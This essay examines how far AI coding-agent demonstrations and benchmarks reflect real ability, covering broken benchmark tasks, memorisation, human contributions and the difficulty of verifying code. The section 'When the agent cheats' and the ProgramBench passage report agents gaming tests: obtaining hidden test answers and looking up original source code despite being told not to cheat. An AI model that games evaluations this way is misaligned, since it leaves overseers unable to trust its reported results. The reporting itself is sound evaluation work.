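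In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which were then reviewed in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, which identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had not flagged, so there may be more broken tasks.

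Many of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that accept only one way of writing the code or descriptions that leave out something the tests require. A few descriptions pointed the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. This was the problem the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review that used agents. So some of the 80.3% was probably unearned, and some of the failures were probably not the models' fault. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell from the score alone by how much.

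OpenAI competes with other companies on these tests, so it is not a neutral judge of them. But it published examples from SWE-bench Verified that anyone can check, and the complaint about pylint is plainly correct.

Reducing one kind of error can easily increase the other. If testers remove every check on names and details, a sloppy solution is more likely to pass. FrontierCode lets a language model adjust the tests to the names an agent has chosen, then runs them as usual. Lu and colleagues also had task writers test their own criteria, first with a wrong solution that might pass and then with an unusual but correct one that might fail. They report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-bench Pro, though the article elsewhere gives the same figure for both kinds of error together. The adjustments rely on a language model's judgement, and outsiders can't audit the tasks as OpenAI audited SWE-bench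 Pro, because Cognition keeps them private to avoid contamination.

### When the agent cheats

A grader can also accept bad work when an agent exploits the test instead of doing the task. METR defines cheating as improving the result through bugs in the test environment or methods that the task forbids. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

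The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores these runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At the doubling rate METR measured from 2024 onwards, growth that large would take more than a year. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

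Counting cheating as failure is the sensible rule for someone who wants the work done, because a real task has no grader from which to take the answer. But this rule can understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Leaving out runs with cheating removes the evidence from several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval becomes extremely wide. Counting cheating as success mostly measures how easy the tests are to exploit. All three rules also treat undetected cheating as honest success.

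METR judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied those benchmark results and had the right to approve METR's article before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A headline figure, whether a time horizon or any other test score, needs to come with an explanation of how the testers looked for cheating and how they scored any they found.

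### Working code, rejected papers

These tasks all had fairly definite solutions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied what happens when an agent has to decide for itself what counts as a good result. They took the research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. The original researchers then reviewed what it produced.

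The agents did all the programming without human help, set up and ran their experiments, and wrote up the results. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, and when they found no effect they presented this as a discovery, although the experiments were too weak to show much either way. An ordinary test suite would not have caught these problems, because code can run correctly even when the experiment is badly chosen.

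The agents failed despite frequent feedback. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and these systems never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They also gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for model use. An objection like "your evidence doesn't support your conclusion" is harder to act on than a list of failing tests, such as MirrorCode's, which identifies specific mistakes. To answer the objection, the agent has to work out what evidence would support the conclusion.

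Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same problems, so the choice of model or harness probably wasn't the main cause. The experiment tests scientific judgement rather than coding ability, so it doesn't undermine a narrow claim about coding, and it even supports the claim that agents can do substantial engineering unaided. It counts against the broader claim that an agent can take over a project in which someone has to decide what the code is for.

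## How much of a result comes from people and existing software

Suppose an agent ports a company's payroll system from COBOL to Java, and the company switches to the new version without a single wrong salary. The code is good and people rely on it, but how much we can conclude about the agent's ability depends on what it had to work with. The company could truthfully say that an AI system ported its payroll system whether the agent had the old source code, a manual, ten years of tests and an engineer who answered its questions every afternoon, or only a one-page description and nobody to ask.

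### What existing software supplies

An agent can get help from source code that the model saw in training, a written specification, a ready test suite, and a working program to copy or compare with. If the agent is replacing an old payroll system, for example, a model trained on thousands of such systems has some idea of how they divide up the work and which unusual cases they handle. The agent can look up what this system must do in the specification, and run the tests to find out which parts are still wrong and when it has finished. If it can also run the old system, it can settle questions that nobody thought to write down. For instance, if neither the specification nor the tests cover two pay changes with the same date, the agent can enter both in the old system and see which one determines the salary.

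The agents that ported Bun had the original source, a porting guide, a large test suite and the old version to compare with. MirrorCode's agents can run the original program and read its documentation and most of its tests, but they can't see its code. Carlini's agents had large test suites and GCC.

A precise target seems to matter a great deal. Tom Adamczewski, one of MirrorCode's authors, explains in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the benchmark defines exactly what the program must print for a given input. An agent can therefore measure its progress and keep working through many times more text than the model can consider at once. He had expected the benchmark to be very hard, but models could already do many of the early tasks before its release. He says MirrorCode helps answer whether AI can do anything in software engineering if told very precisely what to do.

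Browser projects also have unusually good targets in *conformance suites*, which are ready-made tests of whether a browser follows the web standards. In early January 2026, Willison predicted that somebody would have built a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he called these suites "the cheat code". Cursor announced FastRender within weeks, and Willison wrote that he might have been off by three years.

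Agents also readily use existing source code if they can reach it. Yang and colleagues repeated part of ProgramBench with internet access and told the agents not to cheat. Nine AI judges inspected each run, and a majority found cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash. In most of these cases, the agent had looked up the original code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks, so the percentages are rough, but they are high enough to justify cutting off the internet, as ProgramBench, MirrorCode and Carlini all did.

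### Testing whether a model remembers the code

Cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Carlini calls his compiler a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. Traditionally, the phrase means the people writing the new program have never seen the original's code. A model trained on public code has very likely seen GCC and Clang, so the compiler is clean-room only in a weaker sense. The same problem affects almost any test that uses public material. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes contamination as likely simply because models now train on so much of the web.

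Testers usually look for memorised code by giving a model the beginning of a public file and comparing its continuation with the real one. A close match suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it, because some functions have only one natural form, and two programmers working independently may write the same five lines to sort dates.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of each model, one from before and one from after it trained on the code being tested. Both versions received the first line of a function and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. On one set of Python functions, the later version reproduced 1.6% almost word for word and the earlier version reproduced 1.2%, so most of the later version's matches probably didn't come from the additional training.

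They also looked for functions that a model had remembered but rewritten. A model can rename the variables and rearrange the steps, so that the text no longer matches although the function does the same thing. To catch these cases, a coding agent ran the original function and the model's version on the same inputs and calculated

similarity = (inputs on which both behave identically) / (all inputs tried)

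The agent aimed for ten inputs per function. Behaving identically meant producing the same returned value, error messages and changes to files. Meeus and colleagues counted a function as remembered if the similarity was at least 0.8 for the later version of the model and below 0.8 for the earlier one.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met this standard without matching text, depending on the model and the programming language. Comparing text alone missed over 90% of the functions that this method flagged. The percentages are small, but they come from open models much less capable than the ones that write compilers, and the larger of two versions of the same model memorized 20% to 70% more. The functions were only 10 to 50 lines long, so the study can't show whether a model can memorize the design of an entire program.

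On MirrorCode, models rebuilt some programs that the screen found no sign they had memorised, and failed to rebuild some that it flagged. If the screen is reliable, memory was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The Epoch AI summary doesn't describe how the screen works. If it compares text, as nearly all earlier work on remembered code does, it could miss a program whose workings the model remembers.

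Even a perfect screen with this outcome wouldn't show how much memory helped. Suppose 10 of the 25 programs pass the screen and a model rebuilds 14 in total. It might rebuild 4 of the 10 that passed and 10 of the 15 that didn't, which is 40% against 67%. Or it might rebuild 6 of the 10 and 8 of the 15, which is 60% against 53%. Both cases fit Epoch AI's description and give an overall score of 56%, but memory may have helped a lot in the first and apparently not at all in the second. Even separate success rates for the two groups wouldn't be enough to tell, because famous programs are more likely to be in the training data many times and may also be larger or harder. A tester would need to compare programs of similar difficulty, and 25 programs don't allow many such comparisons.

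Another approach is to make the agent write in a different language from the original, so that it can't just repeat the code. MirrorCode does this with languages such as Ada. When Yang and colleagues tried it on ProgramBench, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, those of three GPT models rose by 4.2%, and the rest barely changed. The Claude models may have been relying on memory, or the new language may have suited the task less well. Memory can't explain the rises, but some of the GPT models may write better Python, which agents chose in 51% of runs under the new rule, up from 36%. Changing the language also doesn't stop a model from translating code it remembers.

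The failures are better evidence that memory isn't enough. SQLite and FFmpeg are among the most widely used open-source programs, so models have almost certainly seen their code, yet none of the nine models in the original ProgramBench experiment could rebuild either. Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to unfamiliar code. That seems reasonable, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much lower the scores would be without memory.

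### Does it count if the program already exists?

Sceptics say that an agent that writes another C compiler has only rearranged what it learned from the existing ones. Defenders answer that human engineers learn the same way. For example, Sumner started Bun in 2021, without AI, by porting part of an existing tool called esbuild line by line from Go to Zig, and nobody would take that as evidence that he can't program.

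The comparison is limited because a model can reproduce some code without understanding it. People can't memorise 100,000 lines of code, so an engineer who has studied one compiler and then writes another must have understood much of the first. The same program is therefore weaker evidence when a model writes it. Sumner also went on to choose and build further features for Bun, whereas most rebuilding demonstrations stop when the copy works.

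Remembering existing code helps little with much of the work in a large project. If a new compiler crashes on one of the thousands of files in Linux, the cause is a mistake in the new compiler. Knowing GCC's source doesn't reveal where that mistake is, so an agent has to find it by experiment. Carlini's agents did this repeatedly, which is hard to explain as recitation.

An agent that can only rebuild existing programs would be valuable to a company that wants its payroll system rewritten in Java. Having an original to work from matters much more if someone presents the result as evidence that agents can design new software.

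### What people supply

People also contribute at almost every stage of a demonstration. They choose the task, and may choose a type of program that suits agents. They may settle the *architecture*, meaning the program's main parts and how they fit together. They write or collect the tests, build the harness and correct agents that go wrong. They decide when to stop and which attempt to publish.

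| | C compiler | Bun port | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | chosen by Carlini | chosen by Sumner | 25 programs chosen by Epoch AI and its collaborators |
| Architecture | a few requirements from Carlini, the rest from the agents | mostly copied from the old version | left to the agents |
| Tests | existing suites, plus new ones as problems appeared | Bun's existing suite | fixed before the run |
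| Harness | built by Carlini for this project | about 50 workflows, which Claude wrote and revised at Sumner's request | one simple harness for every program |
| Corrections during the work | changes to the tests and harness | changes to the agents' instructions | none |
| Attempts reported | one per model | one | average of three per task on the leaderboard |

Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the tests, the environment and the feedback. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, watched for mistakes the agents were making and designed new tests to catch them. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks that blocked such changes. The agents couldn't tell how much time was passing and would run tests for hours, so he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. He kept the test output short because the model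 could consider only a limited amount of text. Carlini didn't write the compiler, but an engineer who gave the same 16 agents a one-line request and a bare computer would probably have got a much worse one.

Carlini also decided when the compiler was finished. Adamczewski's impression is that Carlini stopped on gut feeling, once progress seemed to stall and attempts to optimise the compiler were introducing bugs. He doesn't really know the reason, though, and says Carlini may not have wanted to spend more than $20,000.

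Sumner supervised the work more closely. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output for problems, and when he found one, he usually had Claude change the workflow that had produced the bad code instead of fixing the code by hand. Each agent that wrote code had at least two others reviewing it, and the reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. Sumner also compared much of the new code with the old, and he checked that the tests were really running before he merged. He chose to translate everything at once because of his experience with esbuild. Someone who had never ported a large program might have replaced Bun piece by piece, which Sumner thinks would have gone worse.

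MirrorCode's agents get no help of this kind during a run, and one worked for 19 days without human intervention. So MirrorCode is the best evidence of the three for what agents can do unattended. But people had decided what the program should do before the run began, so an agent unsure about a detail could look it up instead of asking someone.

### The same models with different users

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Journey*, measured how much the person giving instructions can matter. They gave 13 models the same 30 long programming tasks, each made up of about 20 smaller ones. Another language model, GLM-5.2, played the user in one of four roles based on records of real people working with Claude Code. At the end of each session, the researchers tested the features that the coding model was supposed to add.

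| Simulated user | Messages per session | Tests of new features passed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | 13.6 | 23.0% |
| Product manager | 7.8 | 30.5% |
| New developer | 25.8 | 35.6% |
| Software architect | 25.9 | 78.5% |

With the software architect, Claude Opus 5 passed 93.6% of the tests, so the tasks were well within its ability. The new developer sent as many messages as the architect, so the number of messages doesn't explain the difference. Their content probably mattered more. A payroll clerk might write that some salaries are wrong, while an experienced engineer might ask the agent to keep pay changes with equal dates in the order they arrived. The engineer has already done the hard part, which is diagnosing the problem.

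Deng and colleagues also gave 11 of the models all the requirements at once, with no conversation. Each model did worse this way than with the architect, but better than with any of the other three users. So the architect seems to have contributed more than a complete list of requirements, presumably by noticing mistakes and asking for corrections.

The real effect may be smaller. The simulated users could run the benchmark's tests to see whether a feature worked, which would make an architect's corrections better informed than usual. A simulated user could also lose confidence and end the session, so some of the non-coder's failures may be features it never requested rather than features the model got wrong. And a language model playing a non-coder may be vaguer or less persistent than a real non-coder.

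It is also unclear whether the models would close the gap by asking more questions. Deng and colleagues credit Opus 5's frequent questions with helping it work out what users want. Opus 5 asked for information in 55% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 19%, but their overall scores were almost the same, at 65.4 and 65.1. Asking may still help a particular model, but it can't be the only way to do well.

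### What "AI wrote 80% of our code" counts

Companies often measure AI's contribution by the share of their code it writes. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google reported that AI wrote 75% of its new code in April 2026. Both figures come from companies that sell AI models. "Merged code" and "new code" may also cover different things, so the difference between the figures doesn't show that Anthropic's programmers use AI more.

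A share of this kind measures who wrote the text of the code. Suppose a payroll engineer spends two days tracing a wrong salary to the date-sorting function and asks the payroll office which rule it wants. She then has an agent write the one-line fix. The agent wrote 100% of the code but contributed very little to finding the problem or choosing the rule. Similarly, Claude wrote nearly all of the Bun port, but Sumner decided to port Bun, chose the language and judged when the port was good enough to merge.

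AI's share of the code can also rise without people writing any less. If a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand and then adds agents that write another 4,000, AI's share is 80%. Verbose code makes AI's contribution look bigger, because the share would have been 67% if the agents had done the same job in 2,000 lines.

These figures are still evidence of a large change. A person or an automated process at Anthropic accepted that code into the company's programs, which is a higher standard than a model having generated it. A rise from a few percent to over 80% in little more than a year would be hard to explain if the code were mostly useless. The figures show that Claude now writes most of the code, but they don't measure how often it could have done the job alone.

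According to an OpenAI figure reported by Help Net Security in September 2026, over half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents worked for four to eight hours involved human intervention. If 60% of all such tasks succeeded, for example, agents would have completed fewer than 30% on their own. An intervention could be anything from approving a command to redesigning the solution, so the figure doesn't show how much work people did. Some of the tasks might have succeeded without intervention.

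Whether an agent needs help depends on more than the length of the task, so OpenAI's figure doesn't necessarily conflict with MirrorCode's 19-day run. In ordinary research and programming, somebody often has to decide which of several reasonable results they want. In MirrorCode, nobody has to decide this, because only one output is correct and the agents can always check what it is.

### One success in ten attempts

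Choosing which attempt to publish is a human contribution that is easy to overlook. If an agent succeeds on 20% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten (its pass@10) is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Someone who runs the agent ten times will therefore usually have a success to publish, even though a single attempt usually fails.

Publishing only the successful attempt also understates the cost. If each attempt costs $250 and an agent succeeds one time in five, it needs five attempts on average, so a buyer should expect to pay about $1,250 per success rather than $250. The Epoch AI leaderboard avoids this problem by reporting the average of three runs per task. For this agent the average would be about 20%, whereas counting the best of three would give 49%.

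Picking the best attempt is fair if a program can do the picking. A company with a reliable test suite could run the agent ten times, keep a version that passes and honestly say that its system works 89% of the time. The person who set up the tests still deserves some credit, but nobody has to read ten versions of the code. This doesn't work if the tests can't separate good attempts from bad ones. Suppose all ten versions of the date-sorting function pass, but only two keep pay changes with equal dates in order. Choosing at random gives a 20% chance of getting a good one. To do better, someone has to notice the problem and read the code, which is an important part of the programming.

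The same calculation applies even if no one runs an agent twice. If ten teams each give the same agent an ambitious project with a 20% chance of success, there is again an 89% chance that at least one team succeeds. Teams whose projects fail may see no reason to write about them. A successful team's report can be accurate in every detail, including the statement that the agent succeeded on the first attempt, and still give readers too favourable an impression of the agent.

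## Why complex code can be easier to generate than to verify

Running an agent ten times and keeping the best version works well if the best version is easy to identify. It often is, because for many problems checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but a finished grid can be checked in a minute or two by confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are unchanged.

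Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. On a sudoku grid with N rows and N columns, checking every row, column and box means reading each of the N² cells three times. The number of readings, 3N², grows as a fixed power of the grid's size, so the check runs in *polynomial time*. Known methods of solving such grids can take exponentially many steps. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems, such as "does this grid have a solution?", for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

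Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Cook applies this to generative AI, whose unreliable output is acceptable if checking it is much easier than producing it.

A task's *verification asymmetry* is the difference between the effort of producing a solution and the effort of checking it. In sudoku and factoring, checking is much easier. But a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so familiar NP examples like these are a poor guide to how hard it is to check a payroll system.

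### Wei's argument about what AI learns

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His reasoning is that developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores, so developers need a way to score the attempts.

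He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, the result closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Preparing in advance can make verification easier. Reading code to check it is tedious, but once someone has written thorough tests, a computer can run them on any number of solutions.

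The mechanism is plausible and fits the fast progress on coding benchmarks, but Wei's evidence for a general law is weaker. He notes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. But he says that hard-to-score benchmarks would have trouble becoming popular, so there are few results on hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law is also difficult to refute, because Wei limits its strongest prediction to tasks that are "possible to solve". Factoring a 2,000-digit number is very easy to verify and nobody can do it, but a defender of the law can say it isn't possible in practice.

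Wei writes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. But he also writes that some data-processing programs take as long to check as to write.

The Instagram example is right only that a layperson can quickly check whether she can upload a photo and see it. The website's owner also needs to know whether strangers can see her private photos and whether the site would survive a million visitors in the same minute, which she can't quickly check. With most large programs, it is similarly easy to confirm that something works once and much harder to confirm that it works for everyone who will use it.

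### A check needs something to check against

The rules of sudoku are complete, so two people who check the same grid carefully will agree on whether it is correct. The date-sorting function's specification was only "oldest first", so even a careful reviewer using it would accept the version that shuffles items with the same date.

Tests have the same gap. Keles argues that a machine can check only what a person chose to state, and doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. One person might test equal dates, while another might test leap years.

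Completing the specification can be as much work as writing the program. A document that defines the right salary for every combination of raises, corrections, unpaid leave and tax codes would contain most of the decisions that make payroll software difficult.

A programmer who writes the function by hand may discover the gap in the requirements when she has to decide what her code does with equal dates, and she can ask the payroll office. If an agent writes the function, it makes that decision, possibly without mentioning it. The reviewer sees a few lines of tidy code and may not realise that there was a decision to make.

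### Why nobody can build a universal checker

Even with perfect specifications, no single program could check all the others. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as "sorts any list of dates correctly". For each such property, no procedure can take any program's code and always determine correctly whether the program has it.

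No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it sorts dates correctly. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program A, we could write a new program that runs A, ignores its output and then sorts a list of dates. If A finishes, the new program sorts the dates correctly. If A runs forever, the new program never starts sorting. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether A finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

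A programmer can often establish that a particular five-line function is correct, even though the theorem rules out a verification procedure that works on every program. Maintainers can also refuse code that is hard to check. Rust's compiler similarly rejects some harmless programs to keep out certain memory faults. A developer can also supply a formal proof with the program, and a computer can check the proof easily even if it was hard to find.

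The theorem's practical meaning is fairly modest. Checking code requires either limits on how people write it or extra work for each program. An agent that writes code without considering how anyone will check it leaves that extra work to someone else.

### A function with 2^128 inputs

Many functions have too many possible inputs to test them all, so exhaustive testing can't stand in for a universal checker. For example, a function might take two 64-bit integers, which are whole numbers that a computer stores as 64 binary digits each. Each integer has 2^64 possible values, so there are 2^128 pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A million computers that each tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10^16 years, which is several hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

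*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) makes a similar calculation for a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years on the machine Dijkstra considered. At a billion pairs a second, it would take about seven months. But the function of two 64-bit integers has 2^74 times as many cases, so faster computers help only with the smallest problems. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none, and that a convincing argument for correctness must use the program's internal structure.

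The number of inputs exaggerates the difficulty, because a program treats most of them alike. A tester who understands the code can pick one case from each group that it handles differently. The hard part is identifying the groups. Suppose the two integers are the times at which two pay changes take effect, and the function fails only when they are equal. Only one pair in 2^64 is equal, so a billion random tests would almost certainly miss the fault, while a tester who thinks of equal times will find it with one test. The fault may still appear every month in the payroll office, where clerks enter corrections with the same date as the mistake.

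Larger programs have more places for such faults. Dijkstra notes that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability something like p^N. For 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is about 37%. The formula treats the components as independent and leaves out mismatches between components that are each correct on their own.

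### What a thousand clean runs establish

A tester who can't try every input can still estimate how often a program fails. Suppose each run independently has probability p of failing. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n when n is large. According to this *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in n runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the same rule for studies of more than 30 people in which nobody had a suspected side effect.

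After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. For a company with 2,000 employees, a failure rate that high would mean about six wrong salaries every month. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs.

Stricter standards quickly become impractical to verify by testing. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers a nuclear safety target of one failure in 10,000. Being 99% confident of meeting it takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) mentions a requirement for aircraft flight control of one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, verifying that would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying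 the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical testing can't feasibly measure the reliability such software needs.

Fixing a bug can also mean that testing has to start over. Littlewood's conservative advice is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the runs since the repair, because the repair may have introduced another fault. If an agent changes the code every few minutes, the count never gets very high.

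The rule holds only for runs drawn at random from real use, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary test suite. Bun's suite has 60,624 tests on Linux, but passing them all would not show that Bun's failure rate is below about one in 20,000, as the same number of random runs would. Programmers usually write tests to find faults, so they choose odd cases and don't repeat the ordinary ones in proportion to how often users meet them. *Rigorously assessing software reliability and safety* (Strigini and Fenton, 1996) says that statistical testing, which imitates real use, "differs starkly" from this traditional kind.

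Sumner's agents also kept changing Bun until the suite passed, so passing it is statistically quite different from passing fresh cases. Held-out tests remove the bias this creates, but they still aren't a sample of real use, because somebody chose them.

Runs drawn from real use may not be independent either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that failures often cluster. A sudden change in driving conditions, for example, can make a self-driving car commit one mistake after another. A payroll system might calculate 20,000 salaries correctly from February to November, which amounts to repeating much the same test, and then get most of December's wrong because the rules for annual bonuses apply only then.

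A program that works reliably in one setting may fail more often in another. Regehr ran 200,000 tests on the repaired C compiler without finding a failure. These results suggest that it rarely fails on the kind of programs his generator writes, but people write different programs. The number of users also affects how often a fault appears. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. One company might never encounter such a fault, but if a million machines were running the program, someone would encounter it about every two days.

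### When generated code is still cheaper

These limits apply to handwritten software as well, so they don't settle whether using an agent is a good idea. That depends on the costs. An agent's code is the cheaper choice if

G + V + M < H

where G is the cost of generating the code, V is the cost of verifying it, M is the expected cost of the faults that verification misses, and H is the full cost of doing the job by hand, including checking and the faults that people miss. M is the chance that the code has a serious fault, times the chance that the check misses it, times the damage it would do.

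In this invented example, a serious payroll fault costs the company $50,000. Writing and checking a new component by hand costs $10,000 and leaves a 2% chance of such a fault, so the expected cost, H, is $11,000. An agent writes the component for $200, but its code has a 30% chance of containing a serious fault. For simplicity, the example assumes that the agent repairs any fault the check finds at no extra cost.

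If a company is replacing an old salary calculation, an engineer can check the new code against the old system by running both on ten years of records and studying the differences. If the company is instead introducing a bonus scheme that no program has ever calculated, the engineer has to read the code and work out with the payroll office what the right answers are.

| | Replacement, with the old system as oracle | New bonus scheme, with no oracle |
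|---|---|---|
| Generation | $200 | $200 |
| Verification | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Chance that the check misses a serious fault | 5% | 40% |
| Expected cost of missed faults | $750 | $6,000 |
| Total with the agent | $1,950 | $12,200 |
| Total by hand | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The agent saves about $9,000 on the replacement and loses $1,200 on the bonus scheme, although its code is equally likely to be faulty in both cases. Making the agent cheaper would hardly matter, because the bonus scheme would cost $12,000 even if the agent were free. If the chance of a serious fault fell below 24%, however, the agent would be the cheaper choice for the bonus scheme too. Reliability matters much less for the replacement, which would cost only $3,450 in total even if 90% of the agent's first versions had a serious fault. This is Cook's point about cheap checking.

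Verification is a serious obstacle mainly for code that has no ready standard of correctness and would do a lot of harm if it failed. If an agent's code only draws a chart for a meeting, and there is a 50% chance of a mistake that would cost $1,000, the company can skip the check and accept an expected cost of $500.

### Demonstrations cluster where checkers exist

Most well-known demonstrations resemble the replacement. The C compiler, the Bun port and MirrorCode all had an existing program to compare with, and browsers have conformance suites. Benchmarks are similar. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks from the past ten years meet his first four conditions.

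Published demonstrations tend to involve tasks that are easy to check, for good reasons. Publishers have to show that the demonstration worked, which is easiest with a checker. Agents also do better work when they can run the checker and correct their mistakes. And if Wei is right about training, models have been trained most effectively on checkable tasks. Each of these would make the published results look good even if agents were much worse at work that nobody can check easily. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others.

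It is difficult to measure how much worse agents are at other work, because someone has to check that work too. Opus 4.7 did much better on MirrorCode than on ProgramBench, which fits the argument because it could see most of the tests on MirrorCode but not on ProgramBench. However, the budgets and programs also differed. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues fits too, since the agents' programming worked but reviewers rejected their papers. Still, two papers on AI research are weak evidence about payroll software. A cleaner experiment would give the same agent the same projects and budget, with and without a checker, and have experts judge both sets of results without knowing which was which.

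For now, a successful port is good evidence that agents can do other ports with similar tests, but much weaker evidence that they could write the new bonus scheme.

### How much software can people check?

Defenders of the demonstrations can reply that much of the software companies pay for has a good checker, including software that doesn't replace an old system. Databases, compilers and file converters often have large test suites or competing programs to compare with. A bug report may include a failing example, which partly checks the repair. The demonstrations are fair evidence that agents can do much of this work.

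People can also build checkers where none exist, as Wei suggests. The payroll office could work out the correct bonuses for several hundred invented employees before anyone writes the program. Suppose this costs $5,000, lowers the cost of each check to $1,500 and reduces the share of serious faults that a check misses to 10%. The agent's first version would then cost $8,200 including the examples, and each later version $3,200, so even the first would cost less than the original $11,000. The examples would also make handwritten code cheaper to check, but they help the agent more because its code is more often wrong.

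AI systems might do some of the checking. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike says that people would struggle to find subtle bugs in an entire codebase written by a language model. But if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can judge whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

A second model's report of a bug can be convincing, since one failing input is often enough to confirm a fault. A report that there are no bugs is less convincing, because it is a claim about every input. If the second model finds 80% of serious faults and a third independently finds 80%, together they miss only 4%. But models trained on similar code may overlook the same faults, so the third may add little. Systems that use several versions of a program for safety rely on a closely related assumption, that separately written versions fail independently,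 which Butler and Finelli identify as the key assumption behind such systems.

Defenders can point out that nobody verifies handwritten software completely either. Strigini and Fenton say that software often proves much more reliable than its tests alone could justify, and they think it reasonable to consider the developer's record. A standard statistical calculation gives the same reliability bound for a program by the best developers available as for one by unskilled amateurs if both pass the same number of tests, although few people would trust the two equally. A company could likewise judge an agent by its record. But a model released last month has hardly any record, and a record consisting mostly of ports wouldn't show how often the model gets a new bonus scheme wrong.

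## What checking AI-written code costs in practice

The agents that ported Bun to Rust added 1,009,272 lines to its repository in 11 days. If a person can read 400 lines an hour carefully enough to find mistakes, reading every line once would take about 2,500 hours, or 63 weeks of full-time work. It would have taken 195 people reading at the same time to keep up with the agents at their fastest, about 1,300 lines a minute.

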